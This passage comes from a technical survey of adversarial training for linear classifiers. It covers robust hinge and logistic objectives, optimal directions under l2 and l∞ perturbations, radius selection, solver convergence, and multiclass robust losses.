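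In the worked example, a penalty of 0.5 on the average loss corresponds to a total budget of 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. The adversary uses all of it on the example with margin 0.4, which lowers the margin to −1.1 and raises the hinge loss to 2.1. The mean loss is then 0.7, which equals the regularised value. This w classified every example correctly before the perturbation, so equality at this w does not require non-separable data; one margin of at most 1 is enough. Some such condition is still necessary. If all three margins were 3, the whole budget could not push any of them below 1.5, so the worst-case loss would be zero while the regularised objective would be 0.5. Xu and colleagues point out that the penalty gives only an upper bound on the worst-case loss when the data are separable, which is always the case for some widely used kernels, including the Gaussian one.

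The theorem covers several other joint budgets. An adversary who may move only one example, by up to c, produces the same objective, because concentrating the budget on one example was already the best strategy. Adding any further penalty on w and b to both sides preserves the equality. Standard SVMs penalise the squared Euclidean length of w instead of the length, which gives the same family of classifiers with a different constant in front of the penalty. The theorem does not cover the logistic loss, because its slope never reaches −1 and the worst case under a shared budget therefore stays strictly below the regularised value whenever w is nonzero.

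Adversarial training usually gives each of the n examples its own perturbation budget ε. An adversary with a shared budget of nε can make every attack that these separate budgets allow, and many others. With 10,000 examples and ε = 0.5, it could use the whole budget to move a single example by 5,000. Viewed as training against this shared-budget adversary, the regularised SVM relaxes exact training by enlarging the set of allowed perturbations.

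Xu and colleagues call separate budgets for each example the conservative choice, which seems to be the opposite conclusion. They start from a fixed total c and look for separate budgets that cover every attack within it. An attack could use all of c on any one example, so each example needs a budget of c. The total is then nc, and the penalty can be n times as large. Whether separate budgets are more or less cautious than a shared one depends on whether the budget per example, ε, is c or c/n.

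The right choice depends on what causes the perturbations. Measurement noise rarely affects every example in the worst possible direction at once, and Xu and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which ordinary regularised classifiers often handled such noise better than classifiers trained with a separate budget for each example. An attacker who can alter every input after deployment has no reason to hold back on some inputs to stay within a shared budget. The regularised objective is an upper bound on the exact one, so training on it still limits the damage from such an attacker, but it also penalises weights that the attacker could not exploit.

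### The best direction for two Gaussian classes

With a simple enough model of the data, one can ask which classifier is best against the adversary without reference to any training set or loss. Suppose the two classes are equally common and an input with label y comes from a Gaussian distribution with mean yμ and covariance Σ. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi show that a linear classifier without an offset has robust accuracy

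Φ( (μ·w − ε‖w‖∗) / √(wᵀΣw) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Setting ε = 0 gives the clean accuracy.

When the noise has the same variance σ² in every direction, the denominator is σ‖w‖₂ and the ratio under l2 perturbations is (μ·w/‖w‖₂ − ε)/σ. The perturbation lowers the ratio by ε/σ for every w, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality w = μ is the best direction for every ε below ‖μ‖₂. At larger radii, the adversary can move each class mean across any boundary through the origin, and no linear classifier has a robust accuracy above 50%.

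Under l∞ perturbations, each weight should have the same sign as the matching entry of μ, and the numerator becomes Σⱼ |wⱼ|(|μⱼ| − ε). A coordinate with |μⱼ| ≤ ε can't increase this sum, so its best weight is zero. For the other coordinates, Cauchy–Schwarz gives weights with magnitudes proportional to |μⱼ| − ε. The best w is therefore proportional to the soft-thresholded μ, where every entry is moved towards zero by ε, stopping at zero.

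With μ = (2, 0.3) and ε = 0.5, the best l2 direction is (2, 0.3) and the best l∞ direction is (1.5, 0). If σ = 1, switching from the first to the second raises accuracy under the l∞ attack from 92.7% to 93.3% and lowers clean accuracy from 97.8% to 97.7%. The choice of direction matters much more when there are many weakly informative inputs, for example when μ has one entry of 2 and 400 entries of 0.1, with σ = 1 and ε = 0.2.

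| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Under l2 attack | Under l∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = μ | 99.8% | 99.6% | 44% |
| w uses only the first input | 97.7% | 96.4% | 96.4% |

The 400 weak inputs together carry as much information as the strong one. An l∞ adversary can reverse all of them at once, so the best classifier against it ignores them and loses two percentage points of clean accuracy. An l2 adversary with the same radius can barely affect them, and ignoring them would reduce accuracy with or without the attack.

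**Unequal variances.** When some inputs are noisier than others, l2 robustness has a cost in clean accuracy too. Without an adversary, the best direction is Σ⁻¹μ, which puts large weights on inputs with little noise. Setting the derivative of the robust accuracy to zero shows that the best direction under l2 is

(Σ + κI)⁻¹μ

for some κ > 0 that increases with the radius. The classifier behaves as if every input had additional noise of variance κ, and its direction approaches μ as ε approaches ‖μ‖₂.

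For example, suppose μ is still (2, 0.3) and ε is still 0.5, but the standard deviations are 1 for the first input and 0.1 for the second.

| Classifier | Direction of w | Clean accuracy | Under l2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best without an adversary | (1, 15) | 99.98% | 29% |
| Best under l2 with ε = 0.5 | (1, 0.71) | 98.6% | 94.5% |

The second input nearly separates the classes on its own because its class means are six standard deviations apart. But each mean is only 0.3 from zero, and the adversary can move it by 0.5. So the claim that l2 robustness does not reduce clean accuracy depends on the noise being equal in every direction, which is rare in real inputs unless someone has rescaled and decorrelated them.

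### Accuracy on new data

A classifier trained on a finite sample only approximates these directions. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi calculate how well exact training performs when the number of examples n and the input dimension d grow in a fixed ratio. For equal variances, they find a threshold for n/d below which some linear classifier almost surely has a positive robust margin on every training example, and above which none does. The threshold falls as the perturbation radius grows.

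Below the threshold, l2 adversarial training gives the hard-margin direction at every radius, so clean accuracy does not change. Robust accuracy still falls as the radius grows, because the attack on the test points gets stronger. Above the threshold, l2 training improves clean accuracy at every plotted value of n/d. With l∞ training, clean accuracy above the threshold first rises with the radius and then falls, and the radius at which it peaks depends on n/d.

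Simulated accuracies almost match the theory's predictions. The simulations used 400 inputs and a random μ of length about 1, and each plotted point is an average over 100 trials. Even the ideal direction w = μ has a clean accuracy of only 84% in this setting, so the problems are hard and estimating w well matters a great deal.

A short calculation helps to explain how a larger l2 radius can improve clean accuracy. Let z be the average of yᵢxᵢ over the training set, which is a natural estimate of μ, and omit the offset. The hinge loss is never below 1 − m, so the exact objective is at least 1 − z·w + ε‖w‖₂. The objective equals 1 at w = 0, so any w that improves on this must satisfy z·w > ε‖w‖₂. The cosine of the angle between w and z must therefore exceed ε/‖z‖₂. As the radius approaches ‖z‖₂, this bound approaches 1 and the trained direction approaches that of z.

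For Gaussian classes with equal variances, z is a good direction for w. With five training examples per input dimension and a μ of length 1, it gives a clean accuracy of about 82%, close to the ideal 84%. The regularised hinge objective satisfies the same inequality, so ordinary regularisation also pulls w towards z. The improvement in clean accuracy is therefore weak evidence for worst-case training in particular. The improvement also depends on the variances being equal. If they are unequal, z still estimates μ, but the direction with the best clean accuracy is Σ⁻¹μ.

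Exact training can also do well when it fits wrong labels perfectly. Chen, Cao and Gu (2021), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, study data with many more inputs d than examples n, with d at least of order n² log n, where a share η of the labels may be wrong. They train with gradient descent on the exact worst case of the exponential loss e^(−m). Under their conditions, the robust error on new data comes close to η, which is about the lowest achievable when the test labels contain the same noise. The conditions require a bounded perturbation radius and a distance between the class means that grows faster than d^(1/4) but no faster than √d.

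In their bound, the attack reduces the classifier's advantage by a term that depends on the choice of norm. This term is ε for lp perturbations with p from 1 to 2, including l2. For p above 2, it is ε times a power of d that approaches √d as p grows.

Chen and colleagues ran simulations with 50 training examples, 2,000 test examples and 10% wrong labels, using radii of 0.1 for l2 and 0.01 for l∞, and averaged 10 runs. Training error reached zero in every setting. When the length of μ grew as d^0.3 or d^0.4, clean and robust error fell steadily towards 10%. At d^0.2, below the range the theory requires, error fell at first and then rose with d. The l2 radius was small compared with the distance between the classes. For d = 200 and a length of d^0.3, μ is about 49 times as long as the largest perturbation. The work thus shows that fitting noisy labels need not ruin a robust linear classifier,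 but the simulations provide little evidence about attacks whose size approaches the distance between the classes.

### Choosing the radius

If the radius describes what an attacker can do, the application determines it. If the aim is better accuracy on ordinary data, the radius is a tuning parameter, and there are a few ways to set it without trying many values.

The training data limit how large ε can usefully be. For a classifier without an offset, w = 0 minimises the exact hinge or logistic objective once ε reaches the norm of z, measured in the same norm as the perturbations. With balanced classes, this is half the distance between the two class averages. The regularised hinge objective has the same limit because it coincides with the exact one near w = 0, where all margins are below 1. The regularised logistic objective is already minimised at w = 0 when ε is half as large, because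 the logistic loss has a slope of −1/2 at a margin of zero. For ε between these two limits, exact logistic training still produces a usable classifier, but regularised logistic training does not.

Xu and colleagues suggest estimating the shared budget c from the noise. If we can put a probability distribution on the total size of the disturbances, averaging the robust objective over that distribution is equivalent to setting c to the expected total. For a guarantee that holds with probability 95%, c should be the 95th percentile of the total. They also propose splitting the training set in half and treating one half as a disturbed copy of the other, which gives an idea of the size and direction of the variation.

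For regression, Ribeiro and colleagues found a default perturbation radius ε that does not require knowing how noisy the outputs are. With squared error, adversarial training sets all weights to zero exactly when ε is at least ‖Xᵀy‖/‖y‖₁, where the rows of X are the inputs and y holds the outputs. Multiplying y by a constant leaves this ratio unchanged. The default radius is the 95th percentile of the ratio when random Gaussian numbers replace y, so a model trained on pure noise has zero weights 95% of the time. Lasso adds a multiple of the l1 norm to the squared error, and that multiple must be proportional to the noise level for a comparable guarantee.

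Ribeiro and colleagues later compared l∞ adversarial training at this default radius with Lasso tuned by cross-validation, which tests many penalties on held-out parts of the training data. When predicting a trait of 504 wheat lines from their genomes, adversarial training had a median R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.35, against 0.38 for Lasso. The interquartile ranges overlap almost entirely (0.27 to 0.46 and 0.27 to 0.41). When an adversary perturbed the test inputs with radius 0.2, adversarial training did better on all seven regression datasets they list. The difference was large on abalone (0.18 against −0.37) and small on diamonds (0.64 against 0.61). These results are all for l∞ regression, so they are not evidence for using the default radius in l2 classification.

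In theory, the same idea applies to classification. One can replace the labels with random signs and set the radius to a high percentile of the norm of z, so that training would usually not fit the random labels. Under l2, for input features with mean zero and variance 1, that radius is roughly √(d/n), or 0.1 with 100 features and 10,000 examples. It may not give the best accuracy on real data, and it does not depend on what an attacker can do.

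Training at the attack radius is not always best, even when that radius is known. In regression experiments by Ribeiro and colleagues, the training radius that gave the lowest error under attack sometimes differed from the attack radius. With limited data, a different training radius may give a lower worst-case loss on new examples. Cross-validation can find such a radius if each validation score measures the loss under attack at the radius expected in use.

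## Algorithms for solving the exact problem and what they cost

There are three main ways to minimise the exact objective: use a general convex solver, take gradient steps, recomputing the worst perturbation at each step, or use a solver designed for this problem. Because the objective is convex, a well-tuned version of each approaches the same minimum value. They differ in running time and, when no finite w minimises the logistic loss, in the direction of w they reach.

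A general solver takes the least effort to set up. The hinge problem is already an LP or an SOCP, and the logistic loss only needs another standard type of cone. Interior-point methods usually reach high accuracy within a few dozen iterations, but each iteration solves a linear system. With n examples, d features and no special structure in the data, this takes on the order of nd × min(n, d) operations, compared with nd for a gradient. With 10,000 examples and 1,000 features, one iteration takes roughly as much computation as 1,000 gradient steps.

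### Gradient steps at the worst perturbation

A gradient method computes the worst perturbation of every example for the current w, treats those perturbations as constants, and takes one step that lowers the loss on the perturbed examples. Under l2 and without an offset, the step is

w ← w + (η/n) Σᵢ sᵢ (yᵢxᵢ − ε w/‖w‖₂)

Here η is the step size, and sᵢ is the rate at which the loss falls as the margin grows at the robust margin rᵢ. For the logistic loss, sᵢ = 1/(1 + e^(rᵢ)), so examples with low robust margins have the most influence. The term yᵢxᵢ moves w towards classifying the example correctly, and the adversary's term shortens w.

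The l2 adversary's gradient term, εwⱼ/‖w‖₂ for each weight wⱼ, is undefined only at w = 0, where ‖w‖₂ has a kink. Under l∞ perturbations, the term is ε times the sign of each weight, and ‖w‖₁ has a kink wherever any weight is zero. Since l∞ training tends to set weights to zero, the solution often lies on a kink. If the best value of wⱼ is zero, the l∞ term pushes wⱼ towards zero with the same strength however small wⱼ is, so steps of a fixed size overshoot and wⱼ oscillates around zero. The l2 term shrinks with wⱼ, provided that other weights stay away from zero.

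Xing, Song and Cheng (2021), in *On the Generalization Properties of Adversarial Training*, find the same difference for squared-error regression with noisy outputs. Even the single l2 kink can disrupt training if the solution lies on it. In one of their l2 simulations, with 10 features, 1,000 examples and ε = 3, the loss kept fluctuating. Their formula implies that zero weights minimize the expected loss in this setting for any radius above about 1.2, so gradient descent was moving toward the kink. They steadied the loss by shrinking the attack whenever the input gradient is small. The smaller attack is still an allowed perturbation, so the smoothed objective is a lower bound on the exact one. Under l∞, the smoothing parameter must shrink faster than 1/d to keep the attack from becoming too weak, and shrinking it that fast requires smaller steps and more of them.

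For l∞ perturbations, any radius below 2 and any large enough number of steps T, Feng and Paudice construct a training set with a single example on which the logistic loss after T steps exceeds a constant that depends only on the radius, whatever the step size. The example has one feature equal to 2 and 16T⁴ features equal to 1/(4T²), which is about 26 billion features for ε = 0.5 and T = 200. The weights on the small features keep changing sign, and if training continues forever, the loss rises infinitely often. The result rules out a guarantee that covers all datasets, but on any fixed dataset that a linear classifier can separate robustly, the loss still falls roughly as 1/T. This example causes no such difficulty under l2, because every step moves w further along x.

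### Moving the kink into a constraint

Ribeiro and colleagues move the kink into a constraint by using the variable t from the cone programs, rescaled by a constant ρ > 0:

minimise over (w, t):  (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(yᵢ w·xᵢ − ρt)  subject to  ρt ≥ ε‖w‖∗

The product ρt replaces the reduction in margin and, as in the cone programs, the optimal value does not change. If the loss is smooth, as the logistic and squared hinge losses are, the new objective is jointly smooth in w and t. This change does not remove the ordinary hinge loss's kink at a margin of 1. An offset b is easy to include because the constraint does not involve it.

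Each iteration takes a gradient step in w and t, then projects the result onto the constraint cone by moving to the nearest point in the cone. The constant ρ keeps t on a similar scale to the weights. For the logistic loss, a step size of 2/λ is safe if ρ² ≤ λ, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of (1/n) Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ.

Suppose the gradient step gives (w̃, t̃). Under l2 there are three cases, which the table illustrates with ρ = 1, ε = 0.5 and w̃ = (3, 4).

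| Condition | Projection | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ρt̃ ≥ ε‖w̃‖₂ | no change | t̃ = 3 gives w = (3, 4), t = 3 |
| ρ‖w̃‖₂ + εt̃ ≤ 0 | w = 0, t = 0 (the tip of the cone) | t̃ = −12 gives w = (0, 0), t = 0 |
| neither | t = ε(ρ‖w̃‖₂ + εt̃)/(ε² + ρ²), w = (ρt/ε) w̃/‖w̃‖₂ | t̃ = 0 gives w = (2.4, 3.2), t = 2 |

Ribeiro and colleagues omit the tip case from their l2 formula. For t̃ = −12, the general formula would give t = −0.4 and w = (−0.48, −0.64), which violates the constraint and reverses the classifier. The omission matters when the radius is large. Starting from w = 0 and t = 0, a logistic step of size γ gives w̃ = γz/2 and t̃ = −γρ/2, where z is again the average of yᵢxᵢ. The tip condition then becomes ε ≥ ‖z‖₂, which is also the condition for zero weights to be optimal, so without the tip case the algorithm would move away from the optimum.

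Under l∞, the projection moves every weight towards zero by ελ, stopping at zero, and raises t̃ by ρλ. The number λ solves

ε Σⱼ max(0, |w̃ⱼ| − ελ) = ρ(t̃ + ρλ)

The published equation omits the factors ε and ρ that should multiply its two sides, so it is correct only if ε = ρ. For w̃ = (3, 4) and t̃ = 0, λ is 7/3, and the projection is w ≈ (1.83, 2.83), t ≈ 2.33. Finding λ involves sorting the weights, so the l∞ projection takes O(d log d) time. The l2 projection requires only the l2 norm of w̃ and takes O(d) time.

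### Convergence rates and running times

Ribeiro and colleagues compare bounds on the excess loss (the current loss minus the minimum) after k steps. The table leaves out constants.

| Method | Cost of one step | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient steps at the worst perturbation | nd | 1/√k |
| Projected gradient with t | nd plus projection | 1/k |
| Projected gradient with t and momentum | nd plus projection | 1/k² |
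| One random example per step, at the worst perturbation | d | 1/√k |
| One random example per step, with t | d plus projection | 1/√k |
| SAGA with t | d plus projection | 1/k |

Reaching an excess loss of 0.001 takes about a million steps at a rate of 1/√k, 1,000 at 1/k and 32 at 1/k². The projection adds little computation to a full gradient step, but when each step uses a single example, the sort needed in the l∞ case can take longer than computing the gradient.

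The bound for projected gradient descent also applies to the extreme l∞ example. When ε = 0.5 and descent starts at zero, it guarantees a loss below 0.07 after 200 steps, no matter how many weak features the example has.

For l2 the advantage of using t is probably smaller. The 1/√k bound allows for kinks anywhere, but the l2 norm has only one, at w = 0. After a few steps w stays away from zero, where the objective is smooth. Charles, Rajput and colleagues (2019) prove in *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* that on separable data, gradient steps at the worst l2 perturbation reduce the logistic objective at a rate of (ln k)²/k, almost as fast as projected gradient descent. The case for t is stronger when the best weights are small, because the curvature of ε‖w‖₂ grows as ε/‖w‖₂. Ribeiro and colleagues show faster convergence with t than with the direct method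 on images of handwritten digits, but for l∞ perturbations of radius 0.01.

Their most striking timing is also for l∞, but for regression instead of classification. On the wheat genome data, their solver converged in less than five minutes, while CVXPY, a general package for convex problems, had not converged after a day. The regression solver uses a different method, which rewrites the square of a sum as the minimum of a weighted sum of squares. For example, (3 + 1)² = 16 is the minimum of 9/η + 1/(1 − η) for η between 0 and 1, reached at η = 3/4. The worst-case squared error has the same form, since it is the square of the sum of the absolute residual and ε‖w‖₁. The solver alternates between choosing the weights and solving a weighted ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on squared coefficients. With more features than examples, each regression takes on the order of n²d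 + n³ operations, which suits a dataset with few wheat lines and many genetic markers. The timing shows how badly a general solver can scale, but it doesn't measure how long l2 classification takes.

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from one random example per step. Smoothing the objective does not improve SGD's convergence rate in the table because the random choice of example still adds noise. SAGA reduces that noise by storing the latest gradient for each example, and Ribeiro and colleagues recommend it for classification when n is large.

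*Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (Sabelli, 2026) analyses SGD for l2 adversarial training when each step uses a new example from a mixture of two Gaussians. The starting w must be nonzero because the gradient does not exist at zero. For both least squares and logistic regression, the random training curve approaches the solution of a system of differential equations as d grows.

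For ordinary least squares without noise, a suitable constant step size brings w steadily closer to the solution. Sabelli shows that no constant step size guarantees this for the l2 adversarial version, even with a single Gaussian class. This is likely because, without an adversary, every example has zero error at the solution, so the gradient noise vanishes there. The adversary adds ε‖w‖₂ to every absolute error, so individual gradients stay nonzero unless w is zero. Up to constants that do not depend on d, the risk evolves as it would in ordinary least squares with a changing step size and a changing ridge penalty. If the process converges, its limit is the solution of a ridge regression.

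### Refitting against fixed attacks

A gradient step changes w a little before the adversary responds. Full refitting instead fixes the current attacks, trains a new classifier on them to completion, and then computes new attacks. People call both procedures "adversarial training", but full refitting can fail on problems that gradient steps solve.

*Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* studies a procedure that alternates between attacking the data and refitting a soft-margin SVM, where the attack can change each feature by up to ε. The features are independent given the label, and each feature's means in the two classes have equal size and opposite sign. Suppose a feature has mean 0.3 in the positive class and ε = 0.5. If its weight is positive, the attack moves the mean to −0.2, so the next fit makes the weight negative or zero. If the weight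 is negative, the attack moves the mean to 0.8, and the next fit makes the weight positive again. With enough such features and strong enough regularisation, the classifiers never converge. In a simulation, the procedure produced a classifier with perfect accuracy on clean inputs and zero robust accuracy.

Balcan and colleagues prove that minimising the exact objective, with the formula for the worst perturbation substituted in, gives these weak features zero weight. This classifier and a suitable attack form a Nash equilibrium, in which neither the learner nor the adversary can gain by changing strategy alone. The attack moves the mean of each weak feature exactly to zero. Refitting does not find this attack because its perturbations always use the full radius.

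Refitting can also cycle under l2, for example with two Gaussian classes that have means μ and −μ, the same variance in every direction, and unlimited data. The attack moves the positive mean to μ − εw/‖w‖₂, and the next fit points in that direction. If w is at a small angle a to μ, the next w is at an angle of about aε/(‖μ‖₂ − ε) on the other side. The angle therefore grows when ε is more than half of ‖μ‖₂, and the fits end up alternating between two directions whose angle to μ has cosine ‖μ‖₂/(2ε). For a μ of length 1, ε = 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.2, both directions are 34 degrees from μ and have a robust accuracy of 88%. Exact training finds the direction of μ, which has a robust accuracy of 97.7%.

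Keeping all earlier attacks in the training set prevents the learner from forgetting them, but may not be enough to reach a large margin quickly. Charles and colleagues study this version under l2 perturbations, with a learner that may return any classifier that separates all the points so far. In the worst case, the number of rounds before it reaches a large margin grows exponentially with the dimension. A high-dimensional sphere has room for exponentially many directions with a minimum angle between each pair, so the learner can keep choosing new classifiers with small margins. This worst case requires a learner that chooses poorly among the separating classifiers, since one that always returned the hard-margin SVM would have the largest possible l2 margin in the first round.

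With gradient steps, the number of rounds is only polynomial. Charles and colleagues first show this for a version of the perceptron, an algorithm that updates w only when it finds an error. Suppose all inputs have length at most 1 and some unit vector u gives every example a margin of at least γ, with ε < γ. Whenever an example has a robust margin of zero or less, the algorithm adds yx − εw/‖w‖₂ to w. (The first update, from w = 0, adds just yx.)

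Each update raises w·u by at least γ − ε. It raises the squared length of w by at most (1 + ε)², because the product of w with the added vector is the robust margin, which is not positive. After k updates, k(γ − ε) is therefore at most ‖w‖₂, which is at most (1 + ε)√k, and so

k ≤ ((1 + ε)/(γ − ε))²

With γ = 0.5 and ε = 0.4, the algorithm makes at most 196 updates before every training example is more than 0.4 from the boundary.

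### The direction reached on separable data

Exact l2 training with the logistic loss can approach the hard-margin SVM direction much faster than training on clean data. *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2019) proves that with a suitable radius, the error in direction after T steps is about 1/√T, compared with 1/log T without an adversary. Ignoring constants, these errors are about 0.001 and 0.07 after a million steps.

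The perceptron calculation helps explain why the radius matters. If γ is the largest possible margin for a unit-length w, then γ times the SVM direction is a weighted average of the vectors yᵢxᵢ. The cosine of the angle between the SVM direction and any classifier with positive robust margins is therefore at least ε/γ. The angle is at most 26 degrees at ε = 0.9γ and 8 degrees at ε = 0.99γ. With T updates, the radius can be within about (1 + ε)/√T of γ, which leaves the cosine short of 1 by a similar amount. This speed-up requires a good estimate of γ, and someone whose radius comes from a real threat cannot tune it this way.

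Under l∞, where the limiting direction depends on the radius, convergence is slow. Feng and Paudice prove that for gradient descent with any constant step size, the error in direction after T iterations is of order ln ln T/ln T. The earlier result of Li and colleagues required step sizes exponentially small in the dimension.

Feng and Paudice use two positive examples, (1/2, 1/4) and (1/2, 1/2), with ε = 1/4 to show that the rate cannot improve in general. On these examples, l∞ training converges in direction to (1, 0), while l2 training at the same radius approaches the SVM direction (2, 1). The l∞ error is close to ln ln T/ln T for large T, which is still about 0.19 after a million steps.

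With squared error, the choice of optimiser matters less, but the solution may not have the largest margin. Khoury (2020) proves in *Adaptive versus Standard Descent Methods and Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* that the l2 adversarial objective has a unique minimum for every radius except possibly one, so any reasonable optimiser finds the same classifier. Without an adversary, the optimiser can matter a great deal. On one dataset Khoury analyses, plain gradient descent from zero finds a classifier that resists l2 perturbations of length close to 1 when there are many examples. Adaptive methods such as Adam, which scale the step separately for each weight, find a classifier that labels every new example positive. The l2 perturbation needed to change this classifier's correct predictions shrinks towards zero as the number of examples grows.

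On the same dataset, adversarial least squares finds the maximum-margin solution only if the radius is small enough, and the limit depends on class balance. For large samples, the limit is about 1 when the two classes are the same size and about 0.5 when one is three times as large as the other.

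## More than two classes

A linear classifier with K classes has a weight vector w_k and an offset b_k for each class, and it predicts the class with the highest score s_k = w_k·x + b_k. If y is the true class, the prediction is wrong when s_j − s_y is positive (or zero, counting ties as errors) for some other class j. The same δ changes all K − 1 of these differences, so how hard the inner maximum is to compute depends on how the loss combines them.

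### The exact robust hinge loss

The multiclass hinge loss of Crammer and Singer depends only on the largest difference:

max{ 0, 1 + max over j ≠ y of (s_j − s_y) }

A perturbation δ adds (w_j − w_y)·δ to the difference for rival j, so by the two-class argument the adversary can raise it by at most ε‖w_j − w_y‖∗. The adversary wants the largest difference to be as large as possible. That means maximising over δ and over j, and the order of two maximisations doesn't matter. It is therefore enough to find the worst perturbation for each rival separately and keep the worst result:

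worst hinge loss = max{ 0, max over j ≠ y of [ 1 + s_j − s_y + ε‖w_j − w_y‖∗ ] }

*Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (Shen, Lin and Wang, 2026) derives this formula for the last layer of a neural network, where the adversary perturbs the layer's input. The formula holds for every norm.

The worst rival can be a class other than the runner-up. In this example, rival A has the higher score, but B's weights differ more from those of the true class, so a perturbation of a given size can raise B's score further relative to the true class's score.

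| Rival | s_j − s_y | Dual norm of w_j − w_y | Worst difference at ε = 0.25 | Worst difference at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 1 | −0.75 | 0 |
| B | −2 | 3 | −1.25 | 1 |

The worst rival is A at the smaller radius, where the worst-case hinge loss is 0.25, and B at the larger radius, where it is 2.

The robust hinge loss is convex in the weights and offsets, because each term in the maximum is a linear function plus a norm of a linear function. Training is again an LP under l1 or l∞ and an SOCP under l2. For each pair of classes, the program needs one variable to bound the dual norm of the difference between their weights. All training examples share these variables. The number of pairs grows from 45 with ten classes to 499,500 with 1,000 classes, so the general solver becomes impractical sooner than with two classes.

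Khim and Loh use a looser bound for several classes. They let the adversary perturb each score separately, which lowers the true class's score by ε‖w_y‖∗ and raises each other class's score by ε‖w_j‖∗. The sum ‖w_y‖∗ + ‖w_j‖∗ is at least ‖w_j − w_y‖∗ and can be much larger. Adding the same large vector to every w_k leaves all score differences, and therefore all predictions, unchanged, but it can make this bound arbitrarily large. The exact formula depends only on weight differences and takes about as much computation to evaluate.

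Khim and Loh's guarantee on new data also weakens as K grows. For a hinge loss capped at 1 and the values from the earlier two-class example, the adversary's contribution to the bound rises from 0.005 for two classes to 0.2 for ten. They suggest that a different proof might remove the factor of K. For l∞ perturbations, *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2018) finds a further term that grows polynomially with the input dimension, unless the limit on each weight vector is in the l1 norm.

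### Cross-entropy under the three norms

Softmax cross-entropy, the usual loss for several classes, combines all the differences:

log( 1 + Σ over j ≠ y of exp(s_j − s_y) )

With two classes, this is the logistic loss. The worst-case version is still convex in the weights, but Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020) point out in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* that it is not smooth everywhere and has no simple analytical form when K is 3 or more. The inner problem maximises a convex function of δ, and a perturbation that raises the score of one wrong class may lower the score of another.

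Shen and colleagues rewrite the inner maximum in a way that shows what makes it difficult. For a probability vector p over the classes, let H(p) = −Σ p_k log p_k be its entropy. Cross-entropy equals the largest value of Σ p_k(s_k − s_y) + H(p) over all p. Exchanging the maximisations over p and δ gives

worst cross-entropy = max over p of { Σ p_k(s_k − s_y) + H(p) + ε‖Σ p_k(w_k − w_y)‖∗ }

The problem no longer contains δ, but it is not concave in p, because the entropy is concave while the norm is convex. A local maximum may therefore not be the global one.

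The choice of norm now affects how hard it is to compute the exact worst case. A convex function on a polytope reaches its maximum at a corner, and the l1 ball in d dimensions has only 2d corners. The largest loss among these corners is therefore the exact worst case, for cross-entropy or any other convex loss and for any number of classes.

The l∞ ball has 2ᵈ corners, and finding the worst one is NP-hard when the numbers of inputs and classes can both grow. Given any graph, we can build a classifier with one input per vertex. We set x, the offsets and the true class's weights to zero. For each edge between vertices u and v, we add two rival classes whose score differences under attack are δ_u − δ_v and δ_v − δ_u. At a corner, every entry of δ is ε or −ε. An edge adds 2 to the sum of exponentials if its ends have the same sign, and e^(2ε) + e^(−2ε), which is larger, if they have opposite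 signs. Finding the worst corner therefore means splitting the vertices into two groups with as many edges as possible between them, which is the NP-hard maximum cut problem.

That proof does not apply to l2, because the l2 ball has no corners. Under l2, any part of δ perpendicular to all the weight differences uses up length without changing the loss, so the adversary can ignore it. The search therefore takes place in at most K − 1 dimensions, even if the input has thousands. Because the loss is convex in δ, some worst perturbation has length exactly ε. With three classes, it lies on a circle, and a search over one angle finds it. With ten classes, the search covers the surface of a ball in nine dimensions, where a fine grid is no longer practical. (For a fixed number of classes, the l∞ problem is also solvable in polynomial time, because the reachable score differences form a polytope with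 on the order of d^(K−2) corners.)

This argument depends on having few classes, because the worst case of some convex multiclass losses is NP-hard to compute even under l2. One example is the version of the hinge loss that adds up max(0, 1 + s_j − s_y) over all rivals instead of using only the largest. Suppose x is zero, the true class has zero weights and a score of 1, and every rival has an offset of zero. For any fixed δ, the loss is then the largest value of Σ w_j·δ over all subsets of rivals, so its worst case is ε times the greatest Euclidean length of Σ w_j over all subsets. Any graph can be encoded in such a classifier, with one rival per vertex and one input per edge. Each edge's input has weight 1 for one of its ends, −1 for the other and 0 for every other vertex. The sum of the weight vectors in a subset has an entry of 1 or −1 for every edge that leaves the subset and 0 for the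 others. Its length is therefore the square root of the number of edges cut, and maximising it is again the maximum cut problem.

### Upper and lower bounds on robust cross-entropy

A simple upper bound on the worst cross-entropy raises every difference by its own maximum:

log( 1 + Σ over j ≠ y of exp(s_j − s_y + ε‖w_j − w_y‖∗) )

The bound holds because no perturbation can raise a score difference by more than the bound assumes, and cross-entropy increases with every difference. Shen and colleagues derive it by replacing the norm of the average weight difference in their formula with the average of the norms. This is equivalent to letting the adversary choose a different perturbation for each rival class. With two classes there is only one rival, so the bound is exact. With more classes, it is also exact if the same perturbation is worst for every rival, which under l2 means that all the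 weight differences point in the same direction.

Suppose the true class has score 0, the two rivals have scores δ₁ and −δ₁ under attack, and the l2 radius is 1. The sum e^(δ₁) + e^(−δ₁) is largest when δ₁ is 1 or −1, so the exact worst-case loss is log(1 + e + 1/e) = 1.408. The bound raises both rivals' scores by 1 and gives log(1 + 2e) = 1.862. The relaxation gap of 0.454 arises because no single perturbation can raise both scores.

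The gap is always less than log(K − 1), whatever the norm or the radius. This limit is 0.69 for three classes, 2.20 for ten and 6.91 for 1,000. To prove it, let M be the largest difference the adversary can force for any rival. Attacking that rival gives a loss above log(1 + e^M), and the upper bound is at most log(1 + (K − 1)e^M). These two values differ by less than log(K − 1). In the example, a radius of 3 brings the gap to 0.67, close to the limit for three classes. The gap is small when one rival stays far ahead of the others even after each has received its own worst perturbation.

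Researchers in geometric programming, where constraints often contain sums of exponentials, face the same difficulty. *Conic Geometric Programming* (2013) notes that Hsiung and co-authors allowed one uncertain quantity to affect several exponents at once, as δ does here, but that their reformulation was inexact. The safe approximation in *Robust Designs via Geometric Programming* (2018) replaces each exponent with its own worst case, as the cross-entropy bound does.

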